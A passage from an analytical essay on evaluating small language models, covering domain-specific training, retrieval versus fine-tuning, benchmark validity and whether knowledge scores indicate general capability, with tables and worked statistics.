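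Post-training made a much larger difference. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral scored 2.5% before post-training and 34.9% after it. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, rose from 2.7% to 40.5%. If the correlation between size and score included the two versions without post-training, the near-zero score of one of the largest models would have hidden much of any relationship. With 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect of size.

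The kind of question probably matters too. One question asks how a line of *Othello* proves the hero's jealousy, when Othello speaks it before he has any suspicions. A model may know the play well and still accept the false premise, so storing more facts would not be enough to fix the problem. Foster and colleagues found that even the strongest models struggled with misleading questions like this one.

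## Adding domain knowledge by training or by lookup

Further training on astronomy papers raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on an astronomy exam from 72.9% to 80.9%, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, without adding parameters. Other experiments also keep the model's size fixed, but remove a field from the training text or let an unchanged model look things up. In most of them, adding or removing knowledge changes scores in that field a lot, but the gains are largest on questions that resemble the supplied material.

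### AstroSage-8B

The astronomy model is AstroSage-8B, which de Haan, Ting and colleagues describe in *AstroMLab 3* (2024). They built it in three steps, starting with continued pretraining, which means resuming next-token prediction on new text. The new text consisted of about 250,000 preprints from 2007 to 2024, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some 800 textbooks. It came to 3.3 billion tokens, compared with roughly 15 trillion in the original training, and the model went through it twice.

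The second step was fine-tuning on questions and answers. A language model wrote over 11 million pairs from the papers, and an automatic check kept the 8.8 million with perfect marks for correctness, relevance and two other criteria. The third step was merging, which averages the parameters of two models. De Haan and colleagues gave their own model a weight of 75% and Meta's instruction-following Llama 25%. Merging raised the exam score, but it probably added no knowledge of astronomy, because the unmerged model reached nearly the same score when they fine-tuned it on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the same answer format.

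According to *AstroMLab 2* (2024), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the 4,425 exam questions, five from each of 885 articles in a journal of astronomy reviews. De Haan and colleagues kept those reviews out of the training text, but many of the research papers they summarise are probably among the 250,000 preprints. Some of the 8.8 million practice questions may also closely resemble exam questions. The 80.9% therefore measures how well the model answers questions about a literature it was trained on. That is a fair test of a specialist, but the score may overstate how well the model would do on new research.

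Training on specialist text does not guarantee higher scores. AstroLLaMA, an earlier model, was the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained further on the abstracts of 326,238 astronomy papers. It and its successors often scored below the general models they were built from, and de Haan and colleagues attribute this partly to too little fine-tuning. AstroSage-8B also lost some general ability at first, scoring below Meta's version on five of six general tests. Merging recovered most of the loss, except in following instructions.

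The 8-point gain is large for this exam. Within families of general models, a tenfold increase in running cost adds about 3.5 points, so 8 points would normally take a 10^(8/3.5), or roughly 190-fold, increase. KEK's *GPT-4o-Level Performance in Astrophysics & Cosmology*, a summary by the Japanese laboratory where de Haan works, puts AstroSage-8B's running cost at about a thousandth of GPT-4o's. In a small test of open answers, three evaluators compared replies to 15 cosmology questions without knowing which model had written them, and preferred AstroSage-8B to Meta's version 73% of the time.

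The exam's human baseline is weak. Two experts from the team each answered about a hundred questions, without references and in around 30 seconds per question, and both scored about 68%. The original Llama 3.1 8B already scored 5 points higher, before any astronomy training. With so few questions, each expert's score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the experts would presumably have scored higher with more time.

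The finished model could not reliably name a paper's first author from its identifier, even though the fine-tuning data included questions about the papers' titles, dates and first authors. De Haan and colleagues suggest that more passes through the data or a higher learning rate might help, which fits the earlier evidence that models need many exposures to store a fact. They also found that larger general models kept an advantage on complex calculations and multi-step reasoning. For the 70-billion-parameter successor in *AstroMLab 4* (2025), reasoning examples made up 22.7% of the fine-tuning data, slightly more than the astronomy questions.

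### Predicting the results of neuroscience studies

A much smaller model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, matched experts on a different kind of test after Luo, Sun and Love trained it on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022 (*Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, 2024). The test, BrainBench, has 200 abstracts from papers published in 2023. Each is paired with a version in which neuroscientists have changed the result, for example from a decrease to an increase, and test-takers must pick the real one.

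The model did not answer any questions. Luo and colleagues calculated how surprising it found each version, using a measure called perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

Here *t* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice.

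The fine-tuned GPT-2 chose correctly 63.5% of the time. A version trained only on neuroscience reached 63% once it had a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, built from neuroscience papers. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) tested 171 neuroscientists, who scored 63.4%, and found that large general models averaged 81.4%.

This result is weak evidence of how much neuroscience the small model knows. The answers are new findings, so no one could have memorized them, and a good guess depends on patterns across earlier studies. Blind guessing scores 50%, so the model's 63.5% falls to 27% after correcting for guessing. The altered abstracts may also contain slightly unusual wording that a next-token predictor can detect. With 200 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the raw score is about 57% to 70%. The result is still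 good evidence that training on field-specific text can help a tiny model a lot when the task is close to predicting text from that field.

### Teaching an 8B model facts from Wikipedia

Unaided recall is the small models' weakest point, and training can improve that too. In the Meta study *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write its own study material. For each document, the model proposed ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one. It then wrote a text for each strategy, and Lin and colleagues trained the model on those texts.

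Active Reading was tested on the 3,449 SimpleQA questions with a Wikipedia source and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. For both tests, the model had trained on the documents containing the answers. The table compares Active Reading with simpler ways to train on the same documents.

| | SimpleQA questions from Wikipedia (%) | FinanceBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
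| Trained on the original text, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Trained on generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Trained with Active Reading | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| No extra training, right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, right document in the prompt | 90.6 | 57.4 |

Repeating the text helped least, as expected from the earlier finding that models need varied wording before they can use a stored fact. The generated questions contained the tested answers more often than the Active Reading texts did, but the model learned less from them. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to Active Reading's greater variety.

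On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the right article. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of training over lookup. The untrained model was the base version, which had not learned to follow instructions, and the 70B model got more from the same articles, scoring 90.6%.

The gains also shrank when the training covered more of Wikipedia. The articles behind the questions make up about 0.1% of it, and adding other articles, up to 16 times as many, lowered recall substantially. Lin and colleagues restored it with a higher learning rate and a larger share of ordinary pretraining text. They then applied the method to all 6 million articles, producing a trillion tokens of study text, or roughly 170,000 per article. After four passes, with an equal amount of ordinary text mixed in, the model scored 23.5% on the full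 SimpleQA, up from 7.3%. The 405-billion-parameter Llama scored 17.1%, and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 scored 24.9%.

A small model can therefore recall more than ordinary training teaches it. But the same 8B model, which learned about two-thirds of the answers from a small set of articles, still missed over three-quarters of SimpleQA after training that covered all of Wikipedia. About 80% of SimpleQA questions have a source in Wikipedia, so missing documents cannot explain most of the failures. Competition among facts for the model's parameters probably explains some of them. The improvement was also concentrated on obscure facts, as the score on the easier TriviaQA rose only from 64.3% to 68.5%.

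### What specialised models forget

Training a model on one field can reduce its knowledge of others. Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They took 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text and selected 8.4 billion each on law, medicine and accounting. At each size, they trained one model on the full collection and one on each field, all with the same amount of computing. This meant going through the full collection once and each field's text seven times.

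The tests were recent Brazilian professional exams, including 478 questions from the bar exam. Malaquias Junior and colleagues averaged 1/*P* over the questions instead of counting right answers. *P* is the probability a model gives to the correct letter, so a lower average is better, and a four-choice question scores 4 if the model gives every choice the same probability. In their own field, the specialist models did better than the general models at every size. The researchers expected the benefit to shrink in larger models, but it didn't.

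These scores do not translate directly into exam marks, because a single confident error can outweigh many good answers. If a model gives the right letter a probability of 1%, that question adds 100 to the total. Malaquias Junior and colleagues also chose each model's best training checkpoint by its result on the test questions. To collect enough text, they had to let loosely related pages through the medical and accounting filters, so the legal results are the most reliable.

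The specialists' losses depended on the subject and on model size. On Portuguese exams in other subjects, the legal specialists did worse than the general models. On English questions from MMLU, which test what Qwen2.5 had learned originally, larger specialists forgot less than general models of the same size. Malaquias Junior and colleagues attribute this to training time, since the 14B model reached its best legal result after 12.6 billion tokens and the 1.5B model needed 33.6 billion. A small specialist needs more training to learn its field, so it can forget more of everything else in the process.

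Teaching a model to chat may also weaken its specialist knowledge. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) cut sentences from research papers just before a technical term and checked how highly each model ranked that term as the next word. For example, one sentence about disease spread stops at "in highly coupled", and the missing term is "metapopulation". In six model families, the chat versions generally did worse than the base versions. Some of that decline may come from a change in style, because a chat model has learned to write replies instead of continuing academic papers.

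### Removing one field from the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) withheld knowledge instead of adding it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the full dataset, and the others on versions without documents related to dual-use biology (research that can be used for good or harm). The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text to keep the token total the same.

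The filtered models scored much lower on questions about the removed field. Exam technique could inflate scores on the original four-choice test, where always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues used 868 questions that other models could not guess from the choices alone. They also showed the model one answer at a time and compared the probability it gave each one. On this measure, the filtered models did no better than chance.

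Scores held up on the parts of MMLU outside biology and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. These models were weak by current standards, so the general tests might have missed small losses. But the models had the same design, size and amount of training, so the comparison is strong evidence that the missing documents caused the drop in biology scores. Kandpal and colleagues found the same effect for single facts in their retraining experiment.

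The effect seems to grow with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models spanning a hundredfold range of sizes. They estimate that this slowed the largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. A larger model can store more medical knowledge, but the extra capacity is of little use if the training text contains none. Removing individual tokens harmed other subjects less than removing whole documents.

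### Training and lookup on the same model

The alternative to training is retrieval, which looks up text when a question arrives and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A program first splits documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, finds the closest passages and puts them into the prompt.

Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2025), in *ECG-LLM*, compared the two approaches in electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on questions and answers drawn from the specialist literature, and let the original model retrieve passages from the same literature. The table gives accuracy on 534 multiple-choice questions that an expert checked.

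| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.0 | 81.5 |
| Fine-tuned | 84.3 | 88.2 |
| With retrieval | 85.0 | 86.5 |

Either method raised the 8B model's score above the original 70B model's. The 0.7-point difference between the two methods is well within sampling error. Both methods had an advantage, though, because the questions came from the same documents as the fine-tuning data and the retrieved passages.

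An experienced cardiologist then wrote 50 new questions and marked the free-text answers. The 8B model with retrieval got all ten factual questions right. The other 40 were more complex and asked, for example, how several characteristics relate to one another. On these, the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the originals and gave more completely wrong answers, while the 8B model with retrieval matched the original 70B model. Ahrens and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning questions were too simple and too alike.

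Multiple-choice scores alone would have made the two methods look equal. Buskila similarly found that medical training did not improve MedGemma 4B's open answers. But one cardiologist and 50 questions are not enough to be conclusive, and Active Reading suggests that more varied training text would have helped.

### Where lookup fails

Retrieved text can omit the fact that decides the question, or include it alongside others that point to the wrong answer. In *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025, revised in 2026) measured both problems on MedQA, the US medical licensing questions. They gave five small models the five medical textbook passages closest to each question. GPT-5, acting as judge, found the deciding fact in the passages for 65% of the questions and misleading text for 22%.

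As an alternative, GPT-5 wrote 3,393 short instructions based on groups of similar training questions. Each contains background facts, a procedure and common mistakes. For example, one question describes a patient with a severe bowel disease and a swollen, rigid abdomen. The textbook passages mention the dangerous widening of the colon among many other facts. The instruction is to take a plain X-ray first and avoid colonoscopy, a test the models tended to choose.

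| | No lookup (%) | Textbook passages (%) | Instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 51.8 | 58.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 57.2 | 62.0 | 69.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62.5 | 67.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 71.2 | 73.6 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78.7 | 79.3 | 84.0 |
| Mean | 64.3 | 68.1 | 74.9 |

Passages barely helped Qwen3.5-4B, probably because they introduced nearly as many errors as they corrected. Across the five models, passages without the deciding fact turned a third of previously right answers into wrong ones. Even when both kinds of text contained the fact, the models corrected only 58% of their errors with passages and 65% with instructions. Randomly chosen instructions lowered the average by 2 points, so the content of the instructions mattered, not just their presence.

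The same study supports the view that many errors on MedQA come from missing facts. Alkiek and colleagues asked each question five times and picked out the ones a model always got wrong. Thinking mode or a majority vote over three attempts fixed under 7% of these, while the background facts from the instructions fixed 20%. In law, background facts fixed only about a tenth, and instructions raised the average score by 3.3 points. Many law questions depend on a single condition that separates two plausible answers, so a model can know the rule and still choose the wrong answer.

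Questions that need several steps remain hard even with the right document. Lin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on FinanceBench with the right document already in the prompt, so retrieval errors could not have lowered its scores. The model scored 84.7% on questions that only ask for information in a filing, but 44.4% on the full set, which also includes calculations and other reasoning.

One response is to retrieve reasoning as well as facts. In *Automated MCQA Benchmarking at Scale*, Gokdemir, Getty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write questions from papers on radiation and cancer biology, then record its reasoning as it answered them. Small models could retrieve either passages from the papers or these reasoning traces. The traces helped every model on these questions, but the test is too easy because the collection included GPT-4.1's reasoning about the same questions the models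 had to answer, with only the final answer removed.

A separate exam of 335 questions for radiation oncologists is a fairer test. The table shows the six models in the small class.

| | No lookup (%) | Passages (%) | Reasoning traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 37.7 | 70.6 | 77.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.4 | 55.1 | 60.5 |
| OLMo 7B | 44.6 | 26.9 | 56.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 54.2 | 57.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.5 | 67.4 | 54.2 |
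| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 | 70.4 | 68.6 |

Gokdemir and colleagues state that traces worked best for every model, but both Llama models did better with passages. The comparison also favours traces, because the table gives the best of three trace styles for each model. SmolLM3's 33-point gain from passages is so much larger than the others that it may partly reflect a problem with its answers in the first test, such as a format the marking program could not read.

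OLMo's score fell by 18 points with passages. It can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, so long passages may have left too little room for the question. Traces raised Llama 3 8B's score from 75.7% to 80.4% on the 189 questions that need no mathematics. On the 146 that do, its score fell from about 55% to about 20%, as calculated from the totals. Evidently, reasoning about one set of numbers can mislead a model that has to work with another.

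### Open-book models and closed-book experts

With instructions, Qwen3.5-4B scores 84.0% on MedQA, 3 points below the 87% usually quoted for experts. Even a score above 87% would not show that the model knows more medicine than an expert, because exam candidates answer from memory, without such help. Equivalent help for a candidate would be notes from a top tutor who had gone through 10,178 past questions and their answers. None of the three lookup studies had people answer the questions, with or without the retrieved text, so nobody knows how much such notes would raise a doctor's score.

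The parameter count also describes only part of a system that includes a library. The MedQA instructions total about 950,000 words, all written by GPT-5. Finding the relevant instructions requires a separate OpenAI model that converts each new question into numbers. A phone could easily store the text, but the tested setup would not have worked offline.

When a test measures what a model has stored, the model and the expert should both answer without references. The model may have trained on the source documents, but then the expert should have a chance to study them too. It would make little sense to compare Active Reading's 66% with the score of a historian who had never read the articles behind the questions.

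An open-book comparison is more realistic for deciding whom to consult, because doctors and engineers look things up at work. Both sides should have the same documents. In ChemBench, the chemists could use references on some questions, but most of the models had none. Having the same documents would not make the two sides equally capable, since GPQA's non-experts could search the web and still did badly.

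Lookup also has practical advantages that test scores don't measure. When a medical guideline changes, someone can edit one instruction instead of retraining the model, and readers can check the retrieved text. But Lin and colleagues point out that retrieval needs more storage and memory and is slower, and that a model may combine facts more easily when they are stored in its parameters. An open-book comparison also has to give people enough time to search. The two astronomers who set the baseline for AstroSage-8B spent about 30 seconds on each question, too little time to find and read a paper.

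## What a knowledge score says about general capability

Qwen3.5-9B gets only about one question in seven right on a test of unaided recall, yet it solves most of the problems from a difficult mathematics contest. A low knowledge score is therefore weak evidence about what else a small model can do. Treating it as strong evidence requires an argument with four steps:

1. The model scores below human experts on a test of some field.
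2. The test measures expertise in that field.
3. Expertise in a field reflects general capability, the ability to do well across many different kinds of task.
4. The model is therefore less capable in general than the experts.

The same small open-weight model can trail human experts on some knowledge tests and outscore them on others. Qwen3.5-9B scores below the expert figure on MedMCQA, but above the expert figure on MedQA and above OpenAI's experts on GPQA Diamond. AA-Omniscience has no expert score for comparison.

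### Whether the tests measure expertise

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed the papers behind 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They assessed construct validity, which is how well a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to test. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of validity, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Under 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

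These percentages are approximate. When the team reviewed 46 of the papers twice, agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review covered only conference papers, so its results may not apply to tests that companies publish themselves.

Bean and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for validity, and the medical exams fall short on at least two. A test should cover all the important parts of an ability, but a written exam leaves out examining a patient and deciding which questions to ask. Two tests of the same ability should also give consistent results. MedGemma 4B scores higher than Ministral 8B on medical questions with answer choices but lower on the same questions without them, so at least one version measures something besides medical knowledge.

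A model can also lose marks for reasons unrelated to expertise. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require a specific output format, such as structured data, which some models have trouble producing. Bean and colleagues warn that complicated instructions lower the scores of weaker models the most. They recommend testing skills like formatting and following instructions separately, so that a formatting error does not count as missing knowledge. Complicated instructions probably lowered Qwen3-8B's score on the maintenance questions, where it often returned several options although only one was right.

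Knowledge tests measure part of expertise, but scores also depend on exam technique and formatting. A large gap on a well-run test is still good evidence that a model lacks some specialist knowledge. It is harder to tell what the gap implies about the model's other abilities.

### Why an exam score reveals more about a person

The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and later research has confirmed this many times. So an employer who sees a high chemistry exam score can reasonably expect the candidate to learn quickly and reason well about other subjects too.

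The link exists partly because people have little time to learn. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{knowledge} \approx \text{exposure} \times \text{share retained}$$

Students on the same course read similar books for a similar number of years, so differences in their knowledge mostly reflect how much each student understood and retained. Reasoning also helps, because a student who understands a mechanism can work out a detail they have forgotten.

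Models train on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would finish about 2.2 billion words in 50 years. The Qwen 3 models trained on 36 trillion tokens, roughly 12,000 times as much text. A model can therefore learn a fact from hundreds of repetitions, without learning quickly. It can also miss a rare fact that a student would learn from one lecture.

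Human experts gain other abilities while they acquire knowledge. A doctor who passes a licensing exam has usually spent years on wards, talking to patients and working in a team. The exam doesn't directly measure the skills this builds, but people who pass usually have them. A model trained on medical text and practice questions can pass without any equivalent experience.

Developers can also change a model's knowledge and skills separately, which is hard to do with a person. Removing biology documents from the training text of a 6.9-billion-parameter model greatly reduced its biology knowledge but left its other scores about the same. Training can improve skills without adding much knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, the 4B Qwen model's score on an index combining many tests rose from 18 to 27 between two generations, while its accuracy on AA-Omniscience barely changed.

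Knowledge and reasoning are imperfectly correlated in people too. Vocabulary and general knowledge hold up better in old age than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems quickly. But the causes that link knowledge to reasoning in people are weak or absent in models, so a reader needs separate evidence that the two go together in a particular model.

### Qwen3.5-9B beyond knowledge tests

Qwen published scores for the 9B model on many other kinds of task. The table compares them with scores for the 4B model from the same family and for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, an earlier Alibaba model with about nine times as many total parameters as the 9B model.

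| | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 65.6 | 55.8 | 68.7 |
| Contest mathematics (HMMT, February 2025) | 83.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Following checkable instructions (IFEval) | 91.5 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Following less familiar instructions (IFBench) | 64.5 | 59.2 | 61.5 |
| Questions about long documents (AA-LCR) | 63.0 | 57.0 | 51.7 |
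| Calling software functions (BFCL-V4) | 66.1 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| Customer service with tools (TAU2-Bench) | 79.1 | 79.9 | 57.4 |
| Long planning tasks (DeepPlanning) | 18.0 | 17.6 | 0.4 |

Scores can't be compared across rows, because a point on an easy test means less than a point on a hard one. The 9B model beats the much larger, older model in every row except programming. Its score of 18.0 on long planning tasks is low, but the older model completed almost none of them.

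Two models with similar knowledge scores can differ widely on other tasks. Qwen reports MMLU-Pro scores of 82.5% for its 9B model and 80.8% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The OpenAI model leads by 17 points on programming but trails by 12 points on questions about long documents.

Independent results broadly agree with the developer's. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning)* (2026) reprints measurements by Artificial Analysis, in which the model scored 66.7% on IFBench and 59% on long documents. It also scored 27.5% on SciCode, a test of programming for scientific research, and 24.2% on a hard set of command-line tasks. The two sets of results differ on customer service (86.8% and 79.1%), probably because Artificial Analysis uses only the telecoms part of that test.

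Part of the 9B model's performance comes from writing a lot. When Artificial Analysis ran the index in March 2026, the 9B model produced about 260 million output tokens, and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 produced 86 million. A small model that reasons at three times the length can partly make up for its size, though the extra reasoning takes time.

The profile shows that a 9B model can be weak at recall and strong elsewhere compared with other models. It does not show how the model compares with people, because none of the rows includes a human score.

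### MiniCPM5-2B and the changing index

The separation is even clearer in MiniCPM5-2B, which has about a fifth as many parameters as Gemma 4 12B. In September 2026 it scored 23 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 12B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* gives Gemma 22 on the same version, a difference small enough to treat as a tie.

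Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports a score of 15 for MiniCPM5-2B on version 4.2, but cautions that scores from different versions are not comparable. The table lists published scores for three small models. A dash means the cited sources give no score for that version.

| Index version | MiniCPM5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | – | 32 | – |
| 4.1.1 | 23 | – | 22 |
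| 4.2 | 15 | 15 (estimated) | – |
| 4.3 | – | 14 | – |
| 4.3.2 | – | – | 14 |

Qwen3.5-9B's composite score from Artificial Analysis fell from 32 to 14 in a few months, not because the model changed but because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests and changed how much each one counts. Version 4.1.1 included GPQA Diamond, while version 4.3 drops it and has more tests of agents doing office work. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B vs Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives the Claude model 30 on version 4.3, and its *Claude Sonnet 5 vs Gemma 4 12B* gives Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 38 on version 4.3.2. A composite score therefore ranks models on one mix of tasks at one time, and a different mix can give a very different result for the same small model.

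Two models with the same overall score can have opposite strengths. MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B tie on version 4.2, but the smaller model answers 8% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and the larger one 16%. On command-line tasks they score 9% and 29%. MiniCPM5-2B catches up partly by abstaining on 71% of the AA-Omniscience questions, which gives it a net score of −12 on that test, compared with −53 for Qwen3.5-9B.

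In OpenBMB's comparison, MiniCPM5-2B scores lower than Qwen3.5-4B on every general knowledge test, including MMLU-Pro (70.8% to 78.0%), but higher on all five coding tests, including LiveCodeBench (69.1% to 56.4%), and all three tool-use tests. OpenBMB ran most of the tests itself, but its LiveCodeBench score for the Qwen model is within a point of Qwen's own figure, so an unfair setup is unlikely to explain the lead in coding.

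The training method helps explain this profile. OpenBMB used reinforcement learning to produce 16 specialist versions of the model for areas such as mathematics, coding and tool use. It then trained the final model to match the token probabilities of all 16. This teaches the model how to work through tasks but adds few facts about law or anatomy. A human student could hardly become an expert programmer this way while remaining behind in every other subject.

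### The best case for the inference

The strongest evidence that a knowledge score reflects general capability is that models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. In OpenBMB's results for nine small models, the MMLU-Pro score correlates at 0.81 with the average over all 34 tests, most of which have little to do with knowledge. Someone who saw only the MMLU-Pro scores could make a fair guess at the overall ranking. This is to be expected, since developers with more computing power, better data and more skilled staff tend to improve many abilities at once.

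Factor analysis and related methods measure how far a set of scores moves together. A simple version describes the score of model *i* on test *j* as

$$x_{ij} = m_j + b_j g_i + e_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the average score on the test, *g* is the model's level on a common factor, *b* is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and *e* is everything else. If *g* accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number describes each model fairly well.

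A small calculation with the OpenBMB results shows how this works. The first tests listed for coding, mathematics, instruction following, general knowledge, long documents and tool use give 15 pairs of tests. All 15 correlations are positive, from 0.21 to 0.81. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of the six scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. The share it captures is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations divided by the number of tests:

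$$\frac{3.86}{6} \approx 0.64$$

One dimension therefore accounts for about 64% of the variation. If the tests were unrelated, the figure would be near 17% in a large sample of models, and chance would raise it well above that in a sample of nine. Nine models are also too few for a precise estimate, but the scores clearly have some variation in common.

The remaining third still matters for individual models. A straight line fitted to the nine models predicts an average of 42.6 for MiniCPM5-2B from its MMLU-Pro score. Its actual average is 53.9, the highest of the nine. Relying on MMLU-Pro alone would have ranked it below Qwen3.5-4B and underestimated its average by about 11 points.

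The factors also depend on which models go into the analysis. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that two factor analyses published months apart found different factors in language models. Psychologists can expect similar results from one decade to the next because human populations change slowly, but the available models, and the training methods that make their scores rise together, change within months.

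### Why a common factor does not place the experts

Even if one factor explained every difference between models, it would not show how far a model is from human experts, because it is calculated only from the models' scores. If every expert scored 30 points higher on one of the tests, the correlations between models would stay the same.

An expert score *h* on test *j* does correspond to some level of the models' common factor, which the equation above gives as

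$$g = \frac{h_j - m_j}{b_j}$$

But this is useful only if different tests put the expert at roughly the same level, and the medical exams do not. On MedQA, the expert score of 87% falls between those of two small models, MedGemma 4B and Qwen3.5-9B. On MedMCQA, the expert score of 90% is above the best of fourteen models, some of them much larger. These expert figures come from different groups and are weakly supported, but even with better ones, people's scores would not have to follow the same pattern across tests as models' scores.

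People and models probably have different strengths and weaknesses. A model may write a correct program in seconds and then lose track of a plan that an ordinary office worker could follow. Averaging these differences into a single gap requires choosing how much each task counts, and the size of the gap depends on that choice.

To measure a general gap between models and people, researchers would need to give both the same broad set of tasks. They could then check whether one factor describes the people and the models together. Comparing a model with experts on one exam cannot substitute for this, however carefully the experts are recruited.

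### Separate levels for knowledge and reasoning

Zhou and colleagues developed ADeLe, a method for describing a model without relying on other models' scores. It rates the demands of each question, then finds the level of demand the model can handle. They rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above.

Five of the scales cover knowledge: natural sciences, applied sciences such as medicine and law, formal sciences such as mathematics, social sciences and the humanities, and everyday life. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and identifying relevant information. The last two rate how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. In one example, a child called Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it may rate 4 for understanding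 other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o made the ratings from written descriptions, with three sample questions for each level. Five people also rated a set of questions and agreed on a consensus, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. So people can understand the scales, though all 289,944 ratings still come from one model.

For each scale, Zhou and colleagues then fit a curve to the model's results, of the general form

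$$P(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - a)}}$$

where *d* is the demand of a question, *P* is the chance that the model answers it correctly, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as demand rises. The model's level on the scale is *a*, the demand at which it succeeds half the time. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has a level of 4.3 for natural science, with an average accuracy of 62% on the questions used. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would push that average below 40% but leave the level at 4.3.

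A profile like this explains failures that one percentage cannot. If a model has level 3 medical knowledge and level 5 reasoning, it will probably fail a question that demands level 4 knowledge and level 1 reasoning, but solve one that demands level 1 knowledge and level 4 reasoning. The model would look weak on an exam full of the first kind of question, and the score would barely measure its reasoning.

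Across 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found that model size largely determined knowledge levels. Training models to write out their reasoning raised other levels, including logical and quantitative reasoning, even in models as small as 7 billion parameters. A 7B Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 got 55.5% of all the questions right, while the 11B version of Llama 3.2, which had no such training, got 46.3%. The two models also differ in other ways, but the result agrees with the separate evidence that recall follows size more closely than GPQA scores do.

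The estimates do not fully separate one ability from another. The researchers estimated knowledge levels from questions on which no other demand was rated higher than knowledge, but another demand could be rated equally high. A model that fails a question rated 4 for both knowledge and reasoning may lack either one. The battery also has few questions at the highest levels, so it cannot measure the strongest models well.

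### How well ADeLe predicts success

If the scales capture real abilities, they should predict which new questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate prediction program for each model, using only each question's ratings and whether the model had answered it correctly. They scored these programs by AUROC, the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen question the model solved above a randomly chosen one it missed. AUROC is 0.5 for blind guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

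| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 7B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Weighted mean of 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

On familiar tasks, an 8B Llama model trained to predict success from the text of each question did as well as the program that used the ratings. On new benchmarks, the Llama model fell to 0.69, compared with 0.75 for the program. The rating scales therefore seem to capture something that carries over between tests, although predictions for the 7B reasoning model on new benchmarks were only modestly better than chance.

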